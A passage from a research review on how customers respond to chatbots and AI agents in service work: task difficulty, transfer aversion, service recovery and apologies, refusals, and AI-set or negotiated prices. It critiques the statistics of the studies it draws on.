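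The evidence for that conclusion is thin, especially for chatbots. Only 92 of the 943 results measure behaviour, and eight of those involve chatbots. For behaviour towards the firm, the average of −0.014 has a standard error of 0.052, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.12 to +0.09. That range extends slightly past 0.1, the largest disadvantage at which Gelbrich and colleagues still count an agent as equivalent.

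Li and colleagues seem to contradict Gelbrich and colleagues. Their average *d* was −0.174 for behaviour and −0.122 for attitudes, a difference that could be due to chance. Once they adjusted for other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.266 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. But they count intentions as behaviour, and only seven of their 287 results come from real-world settings. Gelbrich and colleagues also found clearly negative intentions, so the two teams differ more in how they define behaviour than in what they found about customers.

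Jiang goes further in the other direction, reporting that AI reliably improves behavioural outcomes while its effect on attitudes is more fragile. According to the abstract, AI outperforms people on objective, practical tasks, but people do better where warmth, empathy or judgements about a customer's identity matter. Combining the two brings further gains if work and oversight are divided well, though the gains shrink when coordination is burdensome or responsibility is unclear. Without the full text, we can't tell whether "behavioural" means purchases, intentions or both.

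A survey of intentions may overstate how many customers a firm would lose by automating. Behaviour can also be misleading, because someone who needs a replacement part may buy it no matter who answers and still resent having had to deal with a chatbot.

### The age of the evidence

Gelbrich and colleagues stopped collecting studies in June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Experiments take time to run and publish, so most of the chatbots in their data predate current language models. In about 70 per cent of the studies, participants read a scenario and imagined the service rather than using it, so their answers reflect what they thought machines could do at the time.

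The later collections only partly solve this problem. De Oliveira Santini and colleagues searched until April 2024. Miederer and colleagues searched until November 2025, but their database contains 354 studies, only 27 more than the database they started from. They also dropped behaviour from the analysis, so the newest search adds no evidence on what customers do.

Both teams that looked for a trend found that resistance to digital agents is falling. For more recent chatbots, Gelbrich and colleagues predict an *r* of −0.039, which is close to no preference. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.020 on the *d* scale each year. At that rate, their average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years. Neither team tested whether the gap between simple and complex tasks is also narrowing.

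Newer agents are more capable and more independent than older ones, and these two changes could affect acceptance in opposite directions. Li and colleagues found acceptance 0.475 higher when a study presented the AI as more capable than people at the task, although only 21 results fell into that group. They also found it 0.335 lower when the AI carried out a task itself instead of giving advice. An AI agent that can resolve a billing dispute and then issue the refund differs from the chatbots in these studies in both ways, and the pooled data do not show which change would matter more to the customer.

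## Why would a harder request make customers want a person?

Whether more capable AI agents will win customers over depends on why customers prefer a person now. Researchers have proposed four reasons. Customers may doubt that software can solve the problem, or feel that the request calls for human judgement. They may expect the chatbot to pass them to an employee anyway. Or they may suspect that the firm is saving money at their expense. A customer can have all four reasons at once, but each has different implications for how difficulty affects the preference for a person and what would change the customer's mind.

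| Explanation | Why difficulty would matter | What should remove the preference for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about ability | Customers think software falls further behind people on hard requests | Convincing evidence that the software does as well |
| Subjective task | It matters only if the hard request needs opinion or intuition | Showing that facts can settle the question, or that software can handle feelings |
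| Expected transfer | The chatbot is more likely to fail | A chatbot that rarely fails, or a quick route to an employee when it does |
| Cost-cutting | No obvious reason, since customers could resent automation of simple requests too | A discount, or service that is plainly better than a person's |

### Doubts about ability

The simplest explanation is that customers choose whoever they think will solve the problem. At the Taiwanese bank, customers' view of who was more able reversed along with their preference, although the mediation analysis did not show that one caused the other.

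"Algorithm aversion" is a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs as well as a person. It could come from a low opinion of the software's ability or from plain dislike. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, built a model to tell these apart. In the model, people estimate an answer's quality by combining what they expect from that kind of source with an imperfect impression of the answer itself. They accept the answer if the estimate clears a threshold, which is higher for a source they dislike.

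Customers rely less on their expectations when they can form a clearer impression of the answer. Suppose a customer expects an employee's answers to be 2 points better than a chatbot's. If the customer weighs expectation and impression equally, two identical answers will seem 1 point apart. If the answer is easy to check and the impression gets nine times as much weight as the expectation, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points. Dislike of chatbots has the same effect on the threshold however clear the answer is.

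Based on the model, difficulty may matter partly because customers have to rely on their general opinion of chatbots when they can't easily check an answer. They can easily check a shop's opening hours, for example, but not an explanation of how interest builds up on a cash advance.

In Antoniou's experiment, participants judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Antoniou told them that either economists or AI chatbots had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the economists on either objective or subjective questions, so there was no aversion for the model to explain. People may now think chatbots are as capable as economists on such questions. But the participants were only marking answers, and a customer with money at stake might be more cautious.

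### Subjective tasks

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, argue that people trust algorithms more with tasks that depend on measurable facts than with tasks that depend on opinion or intuition. In one of their six experiments, they advertised advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8 per cent of people clicked on the advertisement for a human adviser and 1.6 per cent on the one for an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 per cent.

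Money and dating differ in many ways besides subjectivity, so another experiment gave a better test by keeping the task the same. An algorithm predicted the value of a stock index. Some participants read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. Among people who also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.36, respectively.

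This suggests that distrust on subjective tasks is largely a doubt about ability. In their journal article on these experiments, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) conclude that people mistakenly believe algorithms lack the abilities such tasks require. This belief may be hard to change, because people also find evidence of an algorithm's superior performance less convincing when the task seems subjective. But the distrust may be less general than it first appeared. Antoniou cites later work by Schaap and colleagues that found little aversion to algorithms in either finance or dating.

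Subjectivity can't explain the reversal at the bank. Calculating a minimum payment is harder than listing what a new card requires, but both questions have a right answer. The explanation fits requests that depend on judgment, such as whether to refund half or all of the price of a spoiled holiday.

### The expected transfer

A chatbot that can't finish a request usually passes the customer to an employee, so a customer who chooses the chatbot risks going through two stages of service instead of one. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent experience with a chatbot or a live agent. Between 77 and 79 per cent of chatbot users waited less than a minute, compared with 24 to 33 per cent of people who used a live agent. But the chatbots resolved only 34 to 42 per cent of requests, while the live agents resolved 79 to 87 per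 cent.

Suppose trying the chatbot takes 3 minutes, and waiting for and talking to an employee takes 12. A customer who starts with the chatbot always spends the 3 minutes, and spends another 12 if it fails. If *p* is the chance that the chatbot succeeds, the expected time is 3 + 12(1 − *p*) minutes. This is less than the 12 minutes for going straight to an employee when *p* is above 3/12, or 25 per cent.

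| Chance that the chatbot succeeds | Expected time, starting with the chatbot | Compared with going straight to an employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 minutes | 1.8 minutes longer |
| 25% | 12.0 minutes | The same |
| 42% | 10.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes shorter |
| 80% | 5.4 minutes | 6.6 minutes shorter |

A harder request lowers *p*, so someone who skips the chatbot because the request is complex may just be saving time and may not distrust or dislike machines in general.

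Kagan and colleagues tested whether people follow this rule. Participants made 33 choices between a live agent and a chatbot. The live agent always succeeded after a wait, while the chatbot was available at once but might fail and send them to the live agent's queue. Participants knew the waiting times and the chance of failure, and then had to sit through three of their choices in real time. In each set of 11 choices, the chatbot was faster in five, slower in five and equal in one, so someone who cared only about expected time would choose it about 5.5 times.

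People chose the two-stage route less often than that, even when nothing identified it as a chatbot. In one version, neither option had a label and the two-stage route always involved both stages, so there was no risk of an unexpectedly long wait. Participants chose it 4.47 times out of 11 when the stages were short and 4.32 times when they were long. (The paper attributes these figures to the other route, apparently by mistake.) Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance transfer aversion. Participants chose the route even less often when they didn't know whether a second stage would be necessary. Across all versions, when the two-stage route was faster, the share of people who took it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than the time rule predicts.

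Whether the service came from a machine mattered less. Labeling the options "chatbot" and "live agent" had no detectable effect on chatbot use when waits were short, and reduced it when waits were long. In a separate test where both gave identical service, about half of the people (56 of 113) chose the live agent. But labels may understate the effect of dealing with a real person. When research assistants played the live agent in an actual chat, chatbot use fell by another 7 percentage points.

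The time rule can include a dislike of transfers. Suppose a customer would give up 3 minutes to avoid one. A failure then counts as 15 lost minutes instead of 12, and the chatbot is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. The success rates in the survey were close to that, so even a mild dislike of transfers could put many customers off trying the chatbot.

Two ways of informing customers helped in the experiments, each in different conditions:

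- Showing the average total time for each route raised use of the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long, but had no detectable effect when they were short.
- A chatbot that admitted when it couldn't solve a problem was more popular than one that always offered a solution, right or wrong. This helped only when waits were short.

Another remedy is to give customers a shorter wait for an employee if the chatbot fails them. In the example, if the employee stage took these customers 9 minutes instead of 12, starting with the chatbot would save time on average as long as it had any chance of success. In the experiments, people chose the chatbot more often when the wait after a failure was shorter. In a simulation by Kagan and colleagues, giving these customers modest priority in the queue cut staffing costs by 11.5 to 14.7 per cent.

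These experiments are the best evidence that the process itself puts people off, but they don't test complexity directly. Participants had no real problem to solve, and each stage lasted about 20 or 40 seconds on average. They also knew the exact chance of success, which real customers have to guess. The journal version of the study, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, reports the same main finding and adds that firms that overlook this reluctance can misjudge how much to spend on technology and staff.

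### Suspicion of cost-cutting

Customers may resent a chatbot even when they think it can help them. Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, found that people rated identical service lower when it came from a bot than when it came from a person. They trace this to a belief that firms automate to cut costs at the customer's expense. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* adds that ratings fell when people thought they were dealing with a bot, whether or not they were.

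The penalty was modest: 8.8 per cent in a coffee shop where a robot took orders and about 8.5 per cent in an online experiment, according to *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary by the marketing newsletter Science Says. When customers got a 20 per cent discount for using the bot, the penalty fell to 0.4 per cent.

A discount doesn't make a bot more capable, so the discount's success suggests that ability was not the main objection. However, the bot was compared with a person who offered no discount, and 20 per cent off might make up for almost any fault. A fairer test would also include a human employee who offered the discount.

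The penalty appeared even for ordering coffee, which is about as simple as a request can be. So suspicion of cost-cutting may lower ratings of automated service in general without explaining why customers want a person more as requests get harder. It would explain that only if customers thought cost-cutting did more harm to complex requests, which these experiments did not test. Suspicion could also matter more in price offers, where it is more obvious that the firm gains at the customer's expense.

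### When difficulty favours the algorithm

Sometimes a harder task makes people rely more on software. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which about 1,500 participants guessed how many people were in a photograph, received advice and guessed again. A label attributed the advice either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct, so only the label differed.

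Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. In the first experiment, people moved 0.108 further on average when the advice came from the algorithm. This advantage was 0.036 larger for hard photographs than for easy ones. For someone whose first guess was 1,000 too low, the extra 0.036 would add 36 people to the revised guess. The effect is small, but it was almost the same in all three experiments.

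The type of task may be one reason. Bogert and colleagues suggest that people may be less comfortable relying on algorithms for negotiation or subjective judgement than for objective tasks such as counting. *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) reports similar experiments in which 419 people wrote captions for pictures and 353 people set bail for defendants. Difficulty did not detectably change how much people favoured the algorithm in either experiment.

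Bogert concludes that the effect of difficulty depended on the type of task, but the bail experiment is too imprecise to show this. The estimated effect of difficulty was −0.002 with a standard error of 0.039, so the true effect could easily be as large as it was for counting. Also, the only thing that made a case "hard" was that participants read that a judge had found it hard. A combined analysis gives firmer evidence for a related claim, that the algorithm's overall advantage was larger for counting than for writing captions.

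The objectivity of the tasks can't fully explain why these results differ from the bank study's, because the bank's questions were objective too. Another difference is that the human alternative in the counting experiments was a crowd with no special skill at counting, whereas a bank employee knows how credit cards work.

Participants in the counting experiments were also taking advice rather than delegating a task. They could partly follow the algorithm's advice and kept control of the final answer. A customer who asks an AI agent to rebook a flight has no partial option and may be stuck with the result. The pooled studies suggest that this difference matters, since acceptance was lower when AI carried out a task than when it gave advice. Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, observes that earlier research on algorithm aversion mostly examined forecasts and recommendations,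 so much of it may not apply to agents that act.

The results are compatible if harder tasks make people more likely to choose whichever they think is better at the task, a person or an algorithm. The experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* (2022) support this. Participants knew how accurate an algorithm was and received feedback on their own performance. Most of them relied on the algorithm for the harder items and ignored or overruled it on the easier ones.

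### What better agents would change

Doubts about ability should fade as agents improve, though perhaps slowly among customers who last used a poor chatbot. Distrust on subjective tasks should also weaken to the extent that it comes from the same doubts. It may persist for moral questions, because someone could object to a machine making a moral decision without doubting its skill. Antoniou cites work by Gogoll and Uhl showing that people hesitate to delegate such decisions to a machine.

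Kagan and colleagues expect people to be much less reluctant to use chatbots once chatbots perform as well as people. But aversion to a transfer should fade only for the requests that agents learn to finish. Suppose a firm's agent goes from resolving 40 per cent of requests to resolving 70 per cent, and all of the gain is on routine requests. A customer whose request still has a 10 per cent chance of success would lose as much time as before by starting with the agent, 1.8 minutes on average. Customers with hard requests would therefore be right to keep asking for a person.

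Customers may still suspect a firm of cutting costs when its automated agent improves, because a better agent may save the firm even more money. In the service-bot experiments, customers rated a bot above a person when it was much faster and answered all their questions, benefits they could see for themselves. An improvement they couldn't see, such as fewer mistakes in the firm's records, would probably do little to change what they think of the firm's motives.

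## Can an automated agent put right a service failure?

Customers have particular reason to question a firm's motives after it fails them. A service failure is any service that falls short of what the customer expected, such as a scratched appliance, a missing meal or a rude receptionist. Wirtz and colleagues expected people to keep doing most service recovery, the work of putting such failures right. In experiments since then, software has done about as well as employees at making up for small material losses, but worse when the customer wanted an apology or felt insulted.

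### Compensation, apology and fairness

Economic recovery gives the customer something of value, such as a refund, a replacement or a voucher. Symbolic recovery acknowledges the wrong through an apology, an explanation or an expression of concern. Customers judge both by whether they seem fair, and researchers distinguish three kinds of fairness:

- Distributive justice concerns the outcome: whether the compensation matches the loss.
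- Procedural justice concerns the process: whether it was quick, efficient and transparent.
- Interactional justice concerns treatment: whether the customer met with respect, empathy and sincerity.

Suppose a kettle arrives dented. An AI agent could find the order, send another kettle and add a voucher within a minute. This is a simple task by Wood's definition, and the agent may satisfy the customer on outcome and process. Treatment is harder to get right, because an apology normally shows that someone recognises the wrong and regrets it. A customer who thinks software can't regret anything may give the agent's apology no weight, and may find the recovery hard to accept even though it was easy to carry out.

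In two experiments reported in *Who did what and when?*, Zhu, Zhang and Wu (2023) found that customers were less satisfied, and less inclined to return, when a chatbot handled the recovery instead of an employee. The gap was larger for symbolic recovery than for economic recovery, and perceptions of distributive and interactional justice helped to explain the difference. The chatbot's disadvantage in symbolic recovery shrank when the recovery was immediate.

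### The same script from a person and a machine

In *The feeling skills gap*, Carrilho, Wagner and colleagues (2025) kept the recovery the same and changed only who provided it, so that any difference in customers' reactions could not be due to an employee apologising better than a chatbot. In their first experiment, 130 people in Portugal read about a household appliance that arrived with deep scratches. An agent called Mario apologised, explained the problem, offered a €15 gift card and had a replacement delivered within two hours. Some participants read that Mario was a person and others that he was a voice-driven AI.

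Satisfaction averaged 6.39 out of 7 with the human Mario and 5.87 with the AI. In the second experiment, 132 Americans also heard a recording of Mario's lines, and the averages were 8.30 and 7.76 out of 9. People who dealt with the AI were therefore highly satisfied, though less so than those who dealt with the human. The gaps correspond to a *d* of about −0.46 and −0.40, compared with −0.06 for satisfaction in the studies that de Oliveira Santini and colleagues pooled. Using a machine may therefore reduce satisfaction more in service recovery than in service generally, although both experiments used the same script.

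Participants also found the AI much less empathetic, by 1.63 points in the first experiment and 1.70 in the second. Since Mario followed the same script in both roles, more sympathetic wording alone may not eliminate the difference. Carrilho and colleagues attribute the difference to "parametric reductionism", the idea that AI reduces a person's experience to a set of fixed variables, but they did not measure whether participants thought of AI this way.

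The effect on future business is less certain. Loyalty was 0.74 points lower with the AI in the first experiment. In the second, the intention to buy again was 0.49 points lower, with a reported p-value of 0.039 from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.08, which is not statistically significant. Willingness to recommend the company did not differ detectably.

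The third experiment varied the skills that the recovery required. All 308 participants read about a scratched tablet, but in one version the recovery called for "feeling" skills and in the other for "thinking" skills. They then rated how well Mario understood and served the customer's needs, which the researchers call customer orientation:

| Recovery calls for | Rating | Employee | Voice AI |
|---|---|---|---|
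| Feeling | Customer orientation | 6.41 | 5.94 |
| Feeling | Empathy | 5.97 | 4.63 |
| Thinking | Customer orientation | 6.08 | 6.18 |
| Thinking | Empathy | 5.77 | 5.31 |

People found the AI less empathetic in both versions, but they rated its customer orientation lower only when the recovery called for feeling. This experiment did not measure satisfaction, so it doesn't show whether the satisfaction gap also disappears for thinking tasks. To check that the two versions differed as intended, the researchers asked participants whether Mario had social or technical skills. The results may therefore reflect how people saw Mario as much as what the problem required.

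Carrilho and colleagues suggest that AI should handle refunds and troubleshooting while employees apologize and reassure customers. That would send some customers through two stages of service, and Kagan and colleagues found that people dislike this.

An unemotional apology might avoid part of the problem. In research described in CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans*, an emotional apology seemed less sincere from a chatbot than from a person, but an unemotional one seemed equally sincere from both. According to Georgia Tech's account of a 2022 study by Han, Yin and Zhang, customers don't expect machines to have emotions and can also react badly when a chatbot expresses positive ones.

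### Lost property and lost respect

The kind of loss a customer suffers also affects who can put it right. *Is a Chatbot More Effective?* (2026) distinguishes utilitarian losses, such as money, goods or time, from symbolic losses, such as respect or status. In three experiments, Chinese participants with an average age of about 24 read about a service failure and how either an employee or a chatbot handled the complaint. They then rated how far they forgave the company, from 1 to 7.

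| Setting | What went wrong | Employee | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (240 people) | Damaged luggage | 4.39 | 4.32 |
| Hotel | Poor staff attitude | 4.24 | 3.53 |
| Taxi (520 people) | Some facilities unavailable | 3.52 | 3.46 |
| Taxi | Passenger's needs ignored | 4.79 | 3.86 |
| Takeaway (995 people) | Free item missing | 4.47 | 4.71 |
| Takeaway | Paid item missing | 4.48 | 3.69 |
| Takeaway | Seller impatient | 4.57 | 3.45 |
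| Takeaway | Seller rude | 4.12 | 3.29 |

When someone had treated the customer badly (a symbolic loss), the employee earned between 0.7 and 1.1 points more forgiveness than the chatbot. For damaged luggage and missing taxi facilities, there was almost no difference. The taxi experiment also measured emotional support and responsiveness as possible reasons. After a symbolic loss, people rated the employee higher than the chatbot on emotional support (4.86 against 3.55), but rated the two about equally responsive.

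In the takeaway experiment, a more severe failure counted against the chatbot only when the loss was material. The chatbot's forgiveness score was about a point lower when the missing item was one the customer had paid for than when it was free, while the employee's score was the same in both cases. The employee's advantage did not grow when the seller was rude rather than impatient. The researchers think people want sincerity after a serious failure, but customers may also have thought an employee was more likely to get their money back. The experiment measured only forgiveness, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

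The researchers conclude that firms must use human agents for high-severity failures. That goes too far, because the "severe" material loss in their experiment was the loss of part of a takeaway order. A firm that applied this standard would send a large share of routine complaints to employees. The experiment also provides little evidence about serious losses, such as a cancelled operation.

The paper has several numerical errors. It describes two F values, 5.99 and 5.73, as non-significant, but in samples of this size both would be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The first means that employees earned more forgiveness overall in the hotel experiment. The second would mean that the chatbot did better than the employee when a free item was missing, but the printed averages imply a value nearer 3.5, just short of significance. The realism scores for the takeaway experiment are identical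 to those for the hotel experiment, which suggests a copying mistake. The abstract gives a total of 1,875 participants, but the three samples add up to 1,755. The larger gap for symbolic losses is more credible than any single figure because it appears in the hotel and taxi experiments and for the milder takeaway failures.

### When a solved problem is not enough

If customers preferred employees only because they doubted that a chatbot could solve the problem, the preference should disappear once the problem was solved. *Chatbot or Human?*, an article in the *Journal of Consumer Behaviour*, reports four studies of complaint handling that are relevant to this question. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis or an analysis after seeing the results.

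In the first study, 200 university participants still preferred a human agent for complaints after a chatbot had resolved their issue. This suggests doubts about the chatbot's ability don't fully explain the preference. But one success is limited evidence of reliability, and a customer might reasonably expect the next complaint to be harder. Someone can also prefer a person without being dissatisfied with the chatbot.

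In the second and third studies, with 75 professionals and 300 online consumers, faster responses made people significantly more willing to accept a chatbot. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that an immediate recovery helps, but it does not show that a fast chatbot would beat an employee who replied just as quickly.

In the fourth study, 160 university students were asked about handovers from a chatbot to a person. They preferred early, user-initiated transfers over ones that came late or were triggered by frustration. An early transfer wastes less of the customer's time, and choosing it gives the customer some control over the process, which is part of procedural justice. Waiting is also risky, because employees at Alibaba were much less able to restore service quality once a customer's mood had worsened, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

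The project used discrete-choice experiments as well as ordinary comparisons between groups. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, such as speed and how much the chatbot can do alone. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters and what people would trade for speed. But the choices are hypothetical, and someone who is actually angry about a lost parcel might choose differently.

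The researchers conclude that an efficient process can still leave customers feeling little connection with the firm. *The role of human interaction in complaint handling*, a survey of 427 people, supports this. Customers whose recovery involved a person thought the recovery was fairer, saw more effort by the company to maintain the relationship, and were more satisfied. The survey cannot show that human contact itself made the difference, because companies may give employees different complaints from the ones they handle digitally, or give those employees more power to compensate customers.

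### When the automated agent caused the failure

In the experiments on scratched goods and rude hotel staff, the software was there to fix a problem that someone else had caused. If a chatbot makes a mistake itself, customers have fresh evidence that it is unreliable. The experiments did not test how customers respond when the same chatbot then tries to fix its mistake.

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, measured how failures by different agents affect brand avoidance, the deliberate rejection of a brand that the customer could easily use. They showed 286 business students a chat in which an agent failed to book a restaurant table. The agent was an employee, a chatbot with a human name and picture, or a plain chatbot. For some students the dinner was a wedding anniversary, and for others it was an ordinary meal. Higher scores mean that people were more inclined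 to avoid the restaurant:

| Occasion | Employee failed | Human-like chatbot failed | Plain chatbot failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dinner | 5.54 | 5.63 | 5.86 |
| Anniversary | 5.04 | 5.61 | 6.02 |

The three agents did not differ detectably for an ordinary dinner, but both chatbots did worse than the employee for an anniversary. In Kuanr and colleagues' averages, avoidance hardly changed for the chatbots when the stakes rose, but it fell by half a point for the employee. This suggests that most of the larger gap came from a milder reaction to the employee, perhaps because participants assumed that a person had at least tried to help. The researchers instead conclude that high stakes make a chatbot's failure more damaging.

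In a later experiment at a large hospital in South Asia, 176 patients imagined that a chatbot had failed to book them a doctor's appointment. The experiment compared a human-like chatbot with a plain one but had no human agent, so it can't show whether patients would have forgiven an employee. When the appointment was a follow-up after heart bypass surgery, avoidance was 3.04 with the human-like chatbot and 5.07 with the plain one. When it was for minor tooth pain, the two chatbots did not differ detectably.

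The plain chatbot had a higher avoidance score when it chatted warmly (5.27) than when it kept to the task (3.87). The human-like chatbot scored 3.34 and 3.58 respectively. Friendliness from a chatbot that otherwise looks like a machine may annoy people who haven't got what they came for, which is another reason to be careful with emotional wording.

Earlier studies reached mixed conclusions about who gets the blame. As Kuanr and colleagues note, Pavone and colleagues found in 2023 that customers blame the company more than the chatbot, because they think a chatbot has less control. That could explain why a chatbot's mistake harms the brand. But Huang and Philp found in 2021 that people were less willing to complain to others after an AI recommendation system failed than after a person did. Both findings could hold, since a customer could avoid a firm without telling anyone why.

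Researchers have also tested what a chatbot should say after it fails. A review by Carrilho and colleagues describes a study by Haupt and colleagues in which messages that sought the customer's empathy worked better after a second failure and when customers blamed the chatbot. Messages that focused on a solution worked better when customers blamed themselves. Song and colleagues found that thanking customers left them more satisfied than apologising, although the difference was smaller when customers were short of time. These studies do not show whether an employee would have done better.

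Most of this evidence comes from people imagining a failure. In *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures*, Cai, Heo and Yan (2025) instead used a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person writes replies that participants believe come from software, to study whether a chatbot or a human agent better limits the damage. This method lets an experimenter give everyone the same failure in a live conversation and change only what they think they are talking to. It tests reactions to the idea of a chatbot, but it can't show how often a real one would fail or recover.

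### AI-written sympathy from an employee

Software can also help with recovery indirectly, by suggesting replies to human agents. Zhang and Narayandas studied this in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, an experiment at a meal-delivery company. Between December 2020 and November 2021, the company gave 138 chat agents access to AI-suggested replies on different, randomised dates. The data cover 256,934 conversations. Zhang and Narayandas also surveyed the company's employees for *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*.

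Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* reports that employees replied 22 per cent faster with the suggestions. Their messages also contained more information, more solutions and, above all, more empathy. The sentiment of customers' final messages rose by about 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2.

Sympathetic wording suggested by AI therefore seems to work when an employee sends it. Together with the Mario experiments, this suggests that customers care about who is apologising as well as the wording. The comparison is loose because employees could ignore or rewrite the suggestions, whereas Mario's script was fixed.

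Sympathy alone does not resolve repeat complaints. In one case, a customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The AI traced the problem to a new fulfilment centre and the employee offered credits, but the cause remained, and the customer replied that this was "not a solution".

The estimates don't clearly support the Harvard Business School AI Institute's statement that AI barely improved sentiment in repeat complaints. They imply an improvement of about 0.26 points for repeat complaints, compared with 0.32 for the baseline group of other enquiries and 0.41 for cancellations. The difference between repeat complaints and the baseline was −0.064, with a standard error of 0.108, so it could easily be due to chance. The example is a convincing account of what AI-written replies can't fix, but the data don't establish that such replies help less with repeat complaints in general.

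The experiment also tested what happens after a chatbot fails and passes the customer to an employee. If the employee replied very quickly, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved their sentiment. This is compatible with the studies in which speed made chatbots more acceptable. Speed helps when customers know they are using software, but it can raise doubts when they have asked for a person and can't tell whether they have reached one.

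Adding a delay is an odd remedy because it makes a customer who has already wasted time wait longer. Zhang and Narayandas also propose telling customers that AI only suggests replies and does not replace the employee. This would address the misunderstanding directly, but they did not test it.

Employees also reacted to the chatbot's mistakes. When it had failed to understand a customer, the share of the AI's suggestions they used was 1.8 percentage points lower. They may have lost confidence in the AI or judged that the customer would not want anything that sounded like a machine.

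### When the answer is no

Some evidence suggests that a refusal does less damage when it comes from a chatbot. CUHK Business School describes research by Shen Hao, Xiong Ji and Yu Shubin that included three studies of refusals. In one, 200 students in southern China received gift vouchers from a fictitious company and could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift. Everyone got the default gift, but students were more accepting of the refusal when it came from the chatbot. Another study, with only female participants, also found less negative attitudes towards the company after a chatbot's refusal.

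The researchers attribute this to customers' low expectations. People expect a chatbot to follow rules, so they don't take its refusal as unwillingness to help. The same belief makes them less appreciative when the answer is yes. In a fourth study, customers whose requests succeeded were less positive about the service if a chatbot had handled them. A firm that makes an exception to its refund policy may therefore earn less goodwill if software delivers the news.

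The refusal result agrees with the pooled evidence from Gelbrich and colleagues, in which unfavourable outcomes removed the chatbot's usual disadvantage. A similar question arises when a machine offers a worse price than the customer expected. But the refusal result is a poor guide to refusing compensation, because the students had lost nothing and only missed out on a gift they preferred, whereas a customer with a broken tablet still has a grievance after the chat ends. A milder rating of the refusal doesn't show that the customer accepts it, and someone who thinks a chatbot was only applying a rule has a good reason to ask for a person who can make an exception.

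## How do customers respond when a machine sets or negotiates the price?

A discount, like a refund outside the policy, is an exception that someone has to approve. Some firms now let software approve discounts, and researchers have tested how customers respond when software sets or negotiates a price. Their response depends partly on who makes the first offer and whether the customer can make a counteroffer.

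### What makes bargaining difficult

In most service requests, the customer and the firm want the same result, such as a parcel arriving. In bargaining, the firm loses every pound the customer saves. Each side also hides the worst price it would accept. Suppose a shop would sell a chair for £400 or more and a customer would pay up to £460. Any price in between suits both, but whoever reveals their limit will probably end up with that price.

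A bargaining agent has to infer what the buyer wants from hints spread over many messages. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,014 test tasks for measuring this skill. The agent also needs authority to make concessions, because it can't negotiate if it can only repeat the list price.

A customer given a take-it-or-leave-it offer can only accept or refuse, whereas in a negotiation they can also make a counteroffer, so refusing may lead to a better price instead of ending the deal. The distinction can blur online, where algorithms set personal prices based on what each shopper does. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat (2024) argues that shoppers can bargain with such systems through their behaviour. According to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, people in his laboratory experiment held back early purchases to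 get lower prices later, and did so more when they knew how the algorithm worked.

### A bad price from a machine

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023) found in *Bad News?* that when an offer was worse than expected, people were more likely to buy, and more satisfied, if it came from an AI rather than a person. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person. In a summary for the American Marketing Association, Garvey and colleagues give the example of an Uber customer whose trip home costs three times as much as the trip out. They expect this customer to be more willing to pay, and to use Uber again, if an AI made the offer.

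Garvey and colleagues explain both results by the intentions people infer. A person who triples a price seems selfish, and one who cuts it seems kind. People see less of either motive in an AI, so they react less strongly to either offer. A humanlike design makes an AI's intentions seem stronger, and a humanlike robot got more credit than a machinelike one for a good offer. By the same logic, it should get more blame for a bad offer. Garvey and colleagues therefore advise firms to make agents look more or less humanlike depending on the situation.

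This agrees with the finding that customers react more mildly when a chatbot refuses a service request than when a person does. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that customers suspect firms of using bots to cut costs, since that suspicion might have made a bad price from a bot seem worse. Perhaps customers consider the firm's motives when they judge a service as a whole, but the agent's motives when they judge a single offer.

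*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports an experiment with real money in which 626 people received an offer of 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly from either an AI or another participant. If they refused, both sides got nothing. When people thought the offer came from an AI, 49.2 per cent accepted it, compared with 37.5 per cent when they thought it came from a person. The paper attributes the difference to a belief that AI decides by reason instead of feeling, which encourages people to do the same. But participants described this belief after making their choice, so some may have been justifying it.

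About half still refused the AI's offer. A milder reaction to a machine does not mean that customers will accept anything.

### Countering a machine's offer

Customers who can haggle may also treat a machine's price as better informed than a person's. In *Bargaining with algorithms*, Shen and Jin (2024) report five studies covering shops, business purchases and sales between individuals. Participants made smaller adjustments in their counteroffers to algorithms than to humans, and believed that algorithms were precise and knew the market. To take an invented example, a customer might offer £460 to a bot that asks £500 for a chair, but £430 to a salesperson who asks the same price. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds, and casting doubt on the AI's accuracy reduced it.

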